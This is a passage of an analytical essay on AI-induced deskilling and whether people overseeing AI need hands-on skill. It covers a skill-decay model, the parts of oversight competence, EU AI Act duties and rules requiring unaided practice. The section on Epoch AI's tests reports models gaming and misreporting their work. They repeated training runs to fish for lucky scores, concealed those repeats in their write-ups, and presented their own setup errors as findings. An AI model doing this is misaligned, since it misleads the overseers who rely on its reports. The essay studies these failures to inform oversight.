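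In the example, the worker with a ten-year horizon would keep a skill of 0.90 instead of 0.86 only if ω, the continuing reward for skill, were about 0.13 a year. That is about an eighth of what a fully skilled person produces unaided. Some people may value their craft that highly, but a rule that depends on workers doing so will work better for screenwriters than for claims processors.

The public's interest has some protection in practice. A hospital can face a lawsuit over a missed cancer, and a doctor who cares about patients already considers their welfare. But lawsuits are rare and slow, and a manager may have left long before a decline in skill harms anyone. Caosun and Aral mention a related problem that no single employer has a reason to prevent. If many firms let the same expertise fade, too few experienced people may be left to train the next generation.

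### Weaknesses of the model

In Caosun and Aral's equation, any level of AI use lowers skill, and someone who uses AI for 5% of tasks eventually loses 5% of their skill. If people could instead keep their full skill by doing at least half their tasks unaided, neither the manager's choice nor the worker's would reduce skill, and the opt-in rule would make no difference.

The Japanese colonoscopy study found no decline in unaided detection after doctors had used AI in about half of procedures for three years. This counts against the equation, by which their skill should have fallen to 0.70 if κ were 0.3. However, the doctors still searched the bowel themselves when the AI was on, so they lost much less than half of their practice.

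Caosun and Aral prove that a long-run loss of output doesn't depend on the exact form of their equations. But the proof assumes that even the first small amount of AI use slows the growth of skill, which anyone who believes in a safe level of use would reject. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model also leaves out new skills that people gain by working with AI, and cases where AI teaches, as it seems to have done for the students who used it to study gene editing.

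Caosun and Aral call the values in their example illustrative, and nobody has estimated κ for a profession. They did compare the model with experiments on which workers gain most from AI in the short run, but they say this comparison doesn't test the model's predictions about skill over time.

A different κ can reverse the conclusion about opt-in rules. With κ at 0.3, someone who stopped practising altogether would take 2.3 years to lose half their skill. Tatel's half-life of about six and a half months for accuracy in physical skills corresponds to a κ of about 1.28. Long professional experience probably fades more slowly than that. If it faded that fast, both the manager and the worker would use less AI, because the loss of skill would affect them sooner.

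The table shows the results for both values of κ and for a worker who doesn't realise that AI use affects skill. All but the first two rows are calculations from Caosun and Aral's formulas, with γ = 1.

| Who chooses | κ | Usage share | Long-run skill | Reaches 0.80? | Reaches 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, three-year horizon | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.75 | No | No |
| Worker, ten-year horizon | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Yes | No |
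| Manager, three-year horizon | 1.28 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Worker, ten-year horizon | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| Worker unaware of skill loss | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | No | No |

With the slower rate, an opt-in rule is enough to meet a requirement of 0.80 but not one of 0.90. With the faster rate, the rule is enough to meet the 0.90 requirement, and the 0.80 requirement can be met without it.

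The last row shows what happens without the assumption that people foresee their loss of skill. A worker who overlooks it uses AI for nearly half of all tasks and ends up with far less skill than the short-sighted manager would have left them. Caosun and Aral say that raising awareness does not prevent skill erosion, and in their model a fully informed worker still loses some skill. By their own formulas, though, long-run skill is 0.86 with awareness and 0.52 without it, a much larger gap than the one between the manager's choice and the informed worker's.

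Claude Code users and Anthropic's staff have usage shares that look more like the unaware worker's. They may have good reasons. For example, their tool may help them far more than the one in the example above, or they may use it in a way that keeps them thinking. They may also be underestimating what they lose. If so, an employer that understood the risk could preserve more skill by limiting AI use than by leaving the choice to its staff.

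## Whether a supervisor needs the skill of doing the work

The fifth premise of the case for an opt-in rule is that people catch AI errors with the same skill they keep by working unaided. But many people judge work they couldn't do themselves. A homeowner who has never laid a roof can tell that a new one leaks, but usually only after it rains.

The U.S. National Academies' report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines expertise as the knowledge or competency needed to accomplish a particular objective. Making a diagnosis and checking one are different objectives, so they may call for different expertise. Even if everyone in a trade stays in practice, how much an opt-in rule can help oversight depends on how far the two kinds of expertise overlap.

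### Four parts of oversight competence

A person draws on at least four things to notice an AI's mistake, work out its cause and correct it. Working without AI trains some of them much better than others.

| Part | What it lets the overseer do | Does unaided work train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | Recognise that a result is unlikely, and explain why | Yes |
| Judging a finished output | Find the fault in work that someone else produced | Partly |
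| Knowing how the AI tends to fail | Look first where mistakes are likely | No |
| Staying attentive | Keep looking after a hundred correct outputs | Very little |

People learn a subject largely by acting and seeing the results, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Judging finished work uses that knowledge differently, because the reviewer has to work out why each line of a draft is there, which the writer already knows. Editors and senior engineers get better at this by reviewing, so unaided work is only part of their training.

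An overseer who avoids an AI won't learn how it fails, because that requires seeing many of its outputs and finding out afterwards which were wrong. A software update can make some of that knowledge obsolete. Attention is a separate problem. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display applied even to motivated people, and the 747 pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was on, despite their thousands of hours of experience.

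An opt-in rule could therefore leave a team in which nobody has everything that oversight requires. If half the members never use AI and the other half use it for everything, the first half won't know how the AI tends to behave, and the second half will be losing touch with the work. The team would be better placed if each member did some work with AI and some without it, or if the two halves reviewed outputs together.

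### Errors that look like good work

The best argument that supervisors need to do the work themselves is that some mistakes look like competent work to a reader. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found several such mistakes in October 2026 when it tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

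Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a task in which a model called GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone reading the write-up would have concluded that AI models often fail at a hard task, which is easy to believe. A researcher who had run such experiments would probably have made the same mistake before and checked the limit first.

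Another Epoch test produced errors that were harder to see. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new technique for training AI. The goal was to match the gains from a recent paper the models had never seen. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. The in-scope part of GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the published gains after Epoch adjusted for its slower training.

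Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the older methods behind them. Little in the write-ups was directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence could have approved them.

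To see through such a write-up, a reviewer has to know how much scores vary by chance and which methods already exist. Researchers acquire much of this subject knowledge by running experiments. But Epoch's reviewers also had the models' transcripts, in which Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). The transcripts might have let a less experienced reviewer catch the trick, which even an expert might have missed without them.

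### What Epoch's graders found

Companies often choose AI systems by their scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions that a computer can usually mark. Epoch combines many of these scores into an index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 Epoch compared this index with hand grading. It graded six recent models against the standard it expects of its employees, and none met that standard on any task.

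GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the index with roughly equal scores. On Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65% and Fable about 82%. An employer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model, or to expect that people would need to correct the work of both. The graders found that models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings of their research. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so an employer who used them as graders could have missed these faults.

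Epoch's results support the fifth premise but don't prove it. The people who set the standard do this kind of work themselves, but Epoch didn't compare them with graders who had never done it or who had stopped two years earlier. The tasks also come from one organisation with its own taste in charts and research.

In its October test, Epoch scored each output against a *rubric*, a list of things that good work should contain. An expert has to write the rubric, but someone with less skill could check many of the items on it. They couldn't check for a fault the expert hadn't thought of, but a company using this method might still need only a few people who can do the work and a larger number who can follow their list.

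### Diagnosing a fault and taking over

Noticing that something is wrong takes the least skill of the three steps in oversight. The 747 pilots noticed nearly every faulty instrument but often handled the fault badly. The programmers who learned a new library with AI fell furthest behind on debugging.

The later steps depend more on the skill of doing the work because they can require the reviewer to do the original job. A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis has to make another, and a programmer who rejects an agent's repair may have to write one. The reviewer may also have less time for this than someone who had worked on the problem from the start.

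How often a supervisor needs the skill of doing the work depends on what else they can do when they doubt the AI. A loan officer who doubts an AI's recommendation can pass the file to a colleague, and a programmer can ask the agent to try again, but a pilot who can't trust the instruments has to fly the aircraft by hand. The argument for unaided practice is therefore strongest in jobs where the person has to take over at once, and weaker where they only have to flag a problem.

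### People tested alone and with AI

A direct test of whether supervisors need the skill would score the same people on unaided work and on catching AI errors, then check whether those who did the work better also caught more errors. Researchers have rarely done this. Dratsch's experiment found that experienced radiologists were the least swayed by wrong AI ratings, but it included no readings without AI.

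The small aneurysm experiment described earlier did test the same nine readers both alone and with the AI, but its results fit the premise less well than they first appear to. On the scans where the AI gave false alarms, the three experience groups were about equally accurate when reading alone, but they differed greatly in how well they resisted the false alarms.

Something other than a better unaided score on those scans protected the veterans. They may have been more confident in their own readings, or they may have seen enough harmless irregularities to dismiss another. Long practice could well have given them either advantage, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from unaided work. But it suggests that an employer who tests staff only on unaided work could overrate a novice's ability to oversee AI. With three readers in each group, the pattern could also be due to chance differences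 in who took part.

In a larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how much AI helped, and radiologists who did worse alone didn't consistently gain more. The AI's errors strongly influenced the results, and wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate overall. The study measured the total effect of AI, so it doesn't separate the errors radiologists caught from the good advice they accepted. The results are still evidence against any simple rule that the best unaided readers get the most from AI.

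### Where checking is easier than producing

In some kinds of work, checking an answer takes far less skill than finding it. Solving a large sudoku may take an hour, but anyone who knows the rules can confirm the solution in a minute.

Mathematics provides a more impressive case. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI had not released it. No physicist had been able to produce such a proof, so overseeing it can't require the ability to produce one.

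Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions and definitions, but people still have to judge whether those definitions express the problem they meant to solve, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. That judgment takes deep knowledge of the subject, which physicists don't get from routine checking. So even in this case, a supervisor needs the first of the four parts, but not the skill of constructing the proof.

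Few jobs have anything like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A company can test a program on some examples, but a hospital that treats a patient one way can't see whether a different treatment would have been better. Many checks also show only that an answer is acceptable, not whether a better one exists. The National Academies describe how an AI routing program in Yokohama removed most of expert taxi drivers' advantage over novices. A novice who follows the program can see that the taxi has arrived, but may not know that another route would have been faster.

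Some office tasks are easy to check without being able to do them. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A reader can often see that a chart is cluttered or mislabeled without being able to draw a better one. An employer could let its staff lose the skill of making charts at little risk if someone still checked the numbers behind them.

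### Managers who oversee specialists

A second objection is that managers can supervise experts whose work they cannot do. A hospital director can oversee surgeons without being able to operate, and the owner of a small firm can employ an accountant without knowing tax law. Perhaps people can supervise AI in the same way.

Some companies already ask people to supervise work in fields they know less well than their own. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, found professionals moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some firms used AI to predict what experts in other departments would have advised, and others used it to help novices perform complex tasks as if they had more experience. In both cases, the tool is useful partly because the user knows less about the field.

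But the hospital director relies on other people who can operate. Surgeons review one another's complications, train new surgeons and testify when something goes wrong. The director can read complication rates because somebody with surgical knowledge decided what counts as a complication. The comparison is therefore good evidence that not every supervisor needs the skill, but it gives little reason to think an organisation can manage when nobody has it.

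Some of the director's other methods work less well on AI. A surgeon has a licence to lose and usually knows when a case is beyond them. An AI system's track record may be much longer than any surgeon's, but it may be a poor guide after an update. A manager can ask a second AI, which will help if the two systems make different mistakes. If they learned from similar material, they may give the same wrong answer.

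*Humans in the Loop* recommends that employers support training in judgment and domain expertise, and that they build tools that make the AI's work easier to follow. It compares the new jobs with those of pilots and power plant operators, who supervise automated systems but must know a great deal about what those systems control.

If only some people need to be able to do the work, an opt-in rule can more easily preserve the necessary skill. A minority who regularly decline AI might be sufficient, as long as difficult cases reach them and there are enough of them to handle those cases. The rule doesn't ensure either condition, and it can't ensure that the people who like working unaided are in the departments where the AI is most likely to fail.

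### When a correction makes the answer worse

The most serious objection is that human oversight can do harm. An overseer who changes a wrong answer to a right one improves the result, but one who changes a right answer to a wrong one spoils it. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. Accuracy after the review is then

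*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, or

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If the AI is right half the time, the reviewer improves the results as long as they correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which they spoil right ones, and at 99%, more than 99 times. So as the AI gets better, a reviewer who once improved the results can start to make them worse, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

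*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

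"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" describes two tasks in which people worked with an AI. In one, they picked out fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but together they managed 69%, so people's corrections lowered the AI's accuracy by four points. In the other, people identified birds in photographs. They scored 81% alone against the AI's 73%, and together they reached 90%. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but people improved on its results only in the task they were better at than the AI.

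These results support the fifth premise because they suggest that people need real knowledge of a subject to correct an AI. But they also limit it, because even workers who have kept all their skill may lower accuracy by overruling an AI that is much better than the most practised person.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's AI systems existed. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so harmful combinations of people and AI are probably more common. On the other hand, participants in the experiments mostly made decisions, and combinations did better at creating content, which is a large part of what people now use AI for. Also, few participants had years to learn how their AI failed.

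Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, may be better at diagnosis than most people who would oversee it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the system, in which several simulated doctors discuss a case, ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

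A doctor reviewing the system's answers to the hard cases would, by the formula above, have to correct wrong answers at nearly five times the rate they spoiled right ones to keep accuracy from falling. If they corrected 20% of the wrong answers but spoiled 10% of the right ones, accuracy would fall from 83% to 78%. If they spoiled only 2% of the right ones, it would rise to about 85%. Restraint therefore matters a great deal, and it depends partly on knowing how far to trust the AI, which unaided work doesn't teach.

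The physicians in the study competed with the AI and did not supervise it, so these review rates are only illustrations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. The comparison may also overstate the AI's advantage over physicians. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that TechCrunch pointed out that hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. Park counts 304 hard cases, so the AI got about 52 wrong. A specialist might have recognised some of those at once.

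An overseer can also investigate a suspected mistake without overruling the AI. A doctor, for example, can order another test before changing the diagnosis, which takes time and money but doesn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. The formula also counts every error equally, so a reviewer who spoils ten unimportant answers and prevents one death lowers accuracy even though they have done some good.

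### A reviewer who has not programmed for two years

The arguments on both sides apply to a job that is becoming common, reviewing the work of a coding agent. Mara, a hypothetical software engineer with ten years' experience, does this job and has written no code by hand for two years. Today the agent has written 600 lines that let a shop's website retry a payment when the bank doesn't answer. It has also written tests, which all pass.

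The code has a serious fault. If the bank takes the money but its reply gets lost, the program tries again and the customer pays twice. The agent's tests cover accepted and refused payments, but not lost replies, because the agent overlooked that possibility when it wrote both the code and the tests.

Mara needs her subject knowledge most. If she once spent a night tracing a double charge, she will probably think of it when she sees the word "retry". Research on skill decay suggests that such well-structured knowledge lasts longer than the steps of an arbitrary procedure. Her two years of reviewing may also have kept some of it fresh. She has kept working, unlike the volunteers in those experiments, so her position is closer to that of the 747 pilots, who flew constantly but often lost their place when they had to navigate without the computer.

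Mara may be better at the third part of oversight than a colleague who always declines AI. She has seen agents write tests that miss the same cases as their code, so she knows that passing tests, which might reassure the colleague, prove little. But neither her programming skill nor her knowledge of agents will help much if she has stopped reading closely, as she might by the thirtieth change of the day when the other 29 were fine.

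People who think checking is easy can point out that Mara doesn't need to rewrite anything. She can ask the agent for a test in which the bank takes the money and doesn't reply, then run it and watch it fail. That takes five minutes and no fluency in the programming language, but she does have to think of the test. She might get the idea from a second agent told to look for ways a customer could lose money.

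The argument that supervisors need practice is stronger if the fault gets through. By then, thousands of customers have paid twice, the agent's repairs keep failing, and Mara has to find the cause in code she has never written or changed. Programmers in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues missed many errors in short programs they had never seen, and most real systems are far larger. After two years away, Mara would probably be slower than those programmers, though she would regain her skill faster than a beginner could learn it.

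So Mara can probably still review routine changes well, but she is weakest at taking over in an emergency. This judgment relies on related evidence, since nobody has tested engineers after two years of only supervising agents. The outlook is worse for a successor who starts with agents and never traces a double charge. They could learn about that danger from a book or a checklist, but would have no experience to alert them to dangers the checklist leaves out.

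### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight and places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them in their work. Three of its articles concern the competence of the people who oversee AI. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

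| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of their staff | Since February 2, 2025; amended July 27, 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can understand, monitor, override and stop | December 2, 2027, for listed uses; August 2, 2028, for regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

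The listed uses include recruitment and credit scoring, and the regulated products include medical devices. The duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment delayed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants therefore has another year before it must put a competent person in charge of the system.

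Article 4 already applies, but lawmakers have weakened it. The earlier wording, on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The current text, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires them to take measures to "support the development of" that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. An employer could apparently comply by offering a suitable course, even if some staff learned little from it.

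AI literacy also covers only part of the competence needed for oversight. The Act defines it as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This could include knowing how an AI tends to fail. It doesn't include the ability to read a scan or debug a program, although employers have to consider their staff's existing knowledge and experience when they decide what to offer.

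Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output when they see fit, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements fit the last three parts of oversight fairly well. But a hospital could buy a system that met all of them and give it to a doctor who could no longer recognise a wrong result.

The hospital's choice of doctor falls under Article 26, which comes closest to requiring the skill of doing the work. Whether it does require that skill depends largely on what "necessary competence" means. A regulator could reasonably decide that someone who oversees diagnoses must be able to make them. But the Act's preamble suggests a different reading, because it explains this competence as, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy deployer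 obligations 2026*, a compliance guide, likewise treats literacy as the foundation for meeting Article 26.

None of the three articles requires anyone to test overseers, retrain them at set intervals or have them do some of the work without AI. Arguably, a deployer breaks Article 26 once its overseers lose their competence, since the duty continues after it appoints them. But if the deployer never measures their skill, it and the regulator may not know about the loss. Mara's employer would face even fewer demands, because ordinary software development is not a high-risk use and only Article 4 would normally apply.

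Article 2 of the Act lets member states adopt laws that protect workers' rights better than the Act does when employers use AI, and lets them encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. A country could probably use Article 2 to pass an opt-in rule. It is less clear that the article covers a duty to practise without AI, because such a duty would protect patients and customers by placing a new demand on workers.

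## Rules that require some work without AI

An employer, regulator or professional body could add a practice requirement to an opt-in rule, so that workers could still decline AI for any task but would have to decline it for some. Requiring workers to do at least a share *p* of tasks unaided would cap each worker's usage share *u* at 1 − *p*. Other requirements do not cap *u* but control when people see the AI's answer, when they take tests without it or when they may start using it.

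*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the remedy for deskilling straightforward in principle, because a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. Someone still has to decide how much practice to bring back, on which cases and at whose expense.

### A fixed share of unaided tasks

The most direct rule sets *p* itself, for example at one case in ten or one day a week. Workers then get that much practice whether or not they enjoy it, so the argument no longer depends on enough of them choosing to decline AI (premise 4). The rule also reduces the disadvantage of working without AI (premise 3). If Ana and Ben both have to work unaided on Fridays, neither falls behind the other, though both could still miss a target that assumes they use AI all five days.

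A website called No AI Fridays proposes that, one day a week, software teams switch off their AI assistants, write code by hand and read the documentation themselves. They may still have an AI tool review their code, because they can learn from its comments. The site lists one adopter, HTMX, a web-development project whose self-described chief executive wrote the page. The proposal is half joking, and the site reports no results.

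A Friday without AI lowers the week's output more when AI saves more time. The loss is 3% if AI cuts the time for each task by 15%, and 16% if AI cuts it by 80%. According to the site, though, a company can easily spare one day a week if AI makes programmers very productive.

Amazon allows engineers to work without AI but doesn't require it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the company revised its guidance to tell engineers to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help. Like METR's developers, engineers who follow this advice will mainly practise the work that AI does badly.

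In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", in which doctors do routine work or simulations with the system disabled. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study that followed AI users over time, proposes alternating aided and unaided work and stresses that practice needs feedback, but it did not test the proposal.

The best evidence for requiring a fixed share of work without AI comes from *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, in which unaided detection at the Japanese centre held steady. Requiring half of the work to be done without AI therefore looks safe, but most employers would want to require much less. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* suggests that the centre's weaker doctors, who did not improve, may need structured feedback as well as the tool.

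It also matters who picks the unaided cases. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists could read each mammogram with or without AI-supported software, but their list of cases already showed which scans the AI had marked as normal. Some read all of those scans with the AI and then switched software for the rest, partly to make the rest easier to discuss with colleagues. They therefore knew that the AI hadn't marked any of their unaided cases as normal. Radiologists who met a practice requirement this way would never practise finding cancer in a scan that the AI had marked as normal. An employer can avoid this problem by assigning unaided cases at random and hiding the AI's result.

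### Short spells of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a little manual work helps people monitor automation. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel while monitoring an automated system that looked after the engines.

In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring fell below a set standard had to do so. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

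All the groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that received the ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more failures once the automation was running again.

Forty minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so the experiment provides little evidence about deskilling. It is more relevant to attention, the part of oversight that long experience protects least. A short period of manual work in the middle of a job may restore attention even though years of earlier practice do not. This is a reason for someone who reviews AI output all day to spread unaided tasks through the week instead of saving them for Friday.

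The control groups had no comparable change of activity, so the participants may have benefited from the break in routine rather than the manual work. The experiment also ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the improvement lasts. Its second group is still a useful model for a workplace rule, because its members had to practice only if they needed to.

### A first judgment before the AI's

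Under another kind of rule, workers record their own answer before they see the AI's. A doctor can then use AI on every case and still practise on every case, including the hard ones. This helps with premise 4. It also helps with premise 5, that the skill people keep is the skill that catches AI errors, because the doctor has an independent answer to compare with the AI's.

Independent human review matters because reviewers can correct an AI's errors only when they don't make the same ones, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out about eye screening. People who see the AI's answer first are more likely to repeat its mistakes, as the inexperienced readers did in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*.

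People who record an answer before seeing the AI's may still abandon it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their judgments. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An employer that kept both the first and the revised answers could at least see how often people changed their minds and whether they were right to.

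Programmers can follow the same rule with the right tools. *Agents That Teach* describes some tools that make learners work on a problem before showing them the AI's code, and others that make them explain the code before accepting it.

A milder approach is to give people feedback on how they are using AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received such feedback did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had never had AI. If that result holds at work, some employers could protect skill without requiring any unaided work, but the study does not cover years of use.

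Judging a mammogram before seeing the AI's result takes some time but doesn't reduce detections, because the AI still checks the image afterwards. The same rule would add more time in colonoscopy, where the AI marks live video, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel once without the AI and again with it.

### Unaided tests and simulator sessions

A periodic test gives people little practice, but it shows whether they are getting enough from their ordinary work, which finished work can't show. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that an AI tool can do a practice task for a learner, and that the output doesn't show whether the learner practised. A loss of skill may then go unnoticed for years.

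In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the position of Europe's main endoscopy society. They recommend that clinics monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI, and 92% of the experts who voted agreed. They also say that clinics might need a period without AI to see its effect on doctors' own ability, and might remove a system that does harm. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that clinics audit performance with and without AI separately.

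These measures would detect a failure of premise 4 but not directly prevent it. To test premise 5 as well, an employer would have to include some wrong AI answers and see whether people caught them.

Simulator sessions let people practise what is too rare or dangerous to practise at work. They help with the part of premise 4 about doing the right tasks unaided, especially taking over when AI fails. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) studied counsellors who used an AI assistant in a large real-world deployment. Most believed it had improved their skills, but more than half of those interviewed worried about losing them. The paper proposes practice with simulated clients, which would let counsellors practise without involving people in crisis.

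In the workshops run by Ehsan and colleagues, cancer staff proposed a monthly drill of planning a treatment without AI. A group of software workers proposed rewriting a piece of code, such as a tax rule, by hand each month. Neither group tested its idea. The army experiment on the 92-step missile procedure offers some indirect support, since trainees who came back for a test and refresher at four weeks did better at six weeks.

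### A training period before AI

A rule that bars newcomers from using AI until they can do the work without it addresses premise 2, that newcomers given the choice will still build the skill. Aircraft maintenance already has a comparable rule. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe how uncertified American mechanics work under a certified one until they have enough experience to take the federal exams. An employer could likewise let people use AI freely once they had passed a test without it, however long that took.

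Of the experts polled by Mori and colleagues, 93% agreed that doctors need basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI. The society still made no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn without it first, because the evidence was too limited. In another letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov proposed periodic sessions without AI during training as a compromise.

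The aneurysm study gives some support for waiting, since experienced readers resisted the AI's false alarms. So does Caosun and Aral's model, in which workers who start below a skill threshold can lose all their skill. But the Polish study of six trainees reported better independent results for those who had learned with AI from the start.

A training period without AI also withholds it from the doctors it helps most. In the trial by Pedersen and colleagues, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. If trainees elsewhere gained as much, withholding AI would mean that doctors found no polyp in about 76 more patients in every 1,000, unless a supervisor spotted what the trainee missed. Pedersen and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, giving trainees priority for AI. However, they did not find that AI taught the trainees anything lasting, so their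 recommendation does more for today's patients than for the trainees' later skill.

The table compares the five requirements.

| Requirement | Premises it helps | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of unaided tasks | 3 and 4 | No decline among Japanese doctors who worked unaided about half the time | The smallest sufficient share is unknown |
| First judgment before the AI's | 4 and 5 | Inexperienced readers resisted false alarms better when they read alone | People may still defer, or give a careless first answer |
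| Periodic unaided tests | 4, by showing when it fails | Soldiers who returned for a test and refresher did better later | Small samples and gaming |
| Simulator sessions | 4, for rare tasks | Mostly proposals outside aviation | Cost and realism |
| Training period before AI | 2 | Experienced readers resisted false alarms | Trainees' patients lose the AI's help |

### What practice could cost a clinic

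Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies and requires its doctors to do 10% of them without AI. If AI raises the detection rate by 5 percentage points, the clinic loses 100 × 0.05 = 5 detections. Suppose AI is also unavailable for another 5% of patients, and practice keeps the doctors' unaided detection rate from falling by 6 points, as it did in the Polish study. Practice then preserves 50 × 0.06 = 3 detections, so the clinic makes two fewer detections overall than it would without the rule.

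Let *g* be the detection that AI adds, *d* the loss of skill that practice prevents and *q* the share of cases in which AI is unavailable. Practice breaks even when *qd* = *pg*, or

*q* = *pg*/*d* = 0.10 × 5/6 ≈ 8.3%.

The five-point improvement is what Pedersen and colleagues expected when they planned their trial. Budzyń and colleagues cite a larger gain of 8.1 points, pooled from 20 randomised trials. With this larger gain, the clinic gives up about eight detections, and AI would have to be unavailable in 13.5% of cases for practice to break even.

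| AI's effect on detection | Detections forgone per 1,000 patients | Net result if AI is unavailable in 5% of cases | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (illustration) | 5 | 2 fewer | 8.3% |
| 8.1 points (pooled trials) | 8.1 | 5.1 fewer | 13.5% |
| None | 0 | 3 more | 0% |

The last row is more realistic than it may look. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did not find more polyps with AI than without it, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a randomised trial in ordinary practice that found no benefit either. Patients are no worse off when doctors work without AI that adds nothing. A clinic could therefore reduce the harm to patients from unaided practice by measuring how much AI helps each group of doctors and assigning most of the unaided cases to those it helps least.

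The calculation assumes that patients seen without AI resemble the others, that outages come on top of the required 10%, and that doctors who practise without AI keep all the skill they would otherwise lose. The last assumption is the weakest, because the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did nearly half their procedures without AI. A 10% requirement would probably not have prevented that fall.

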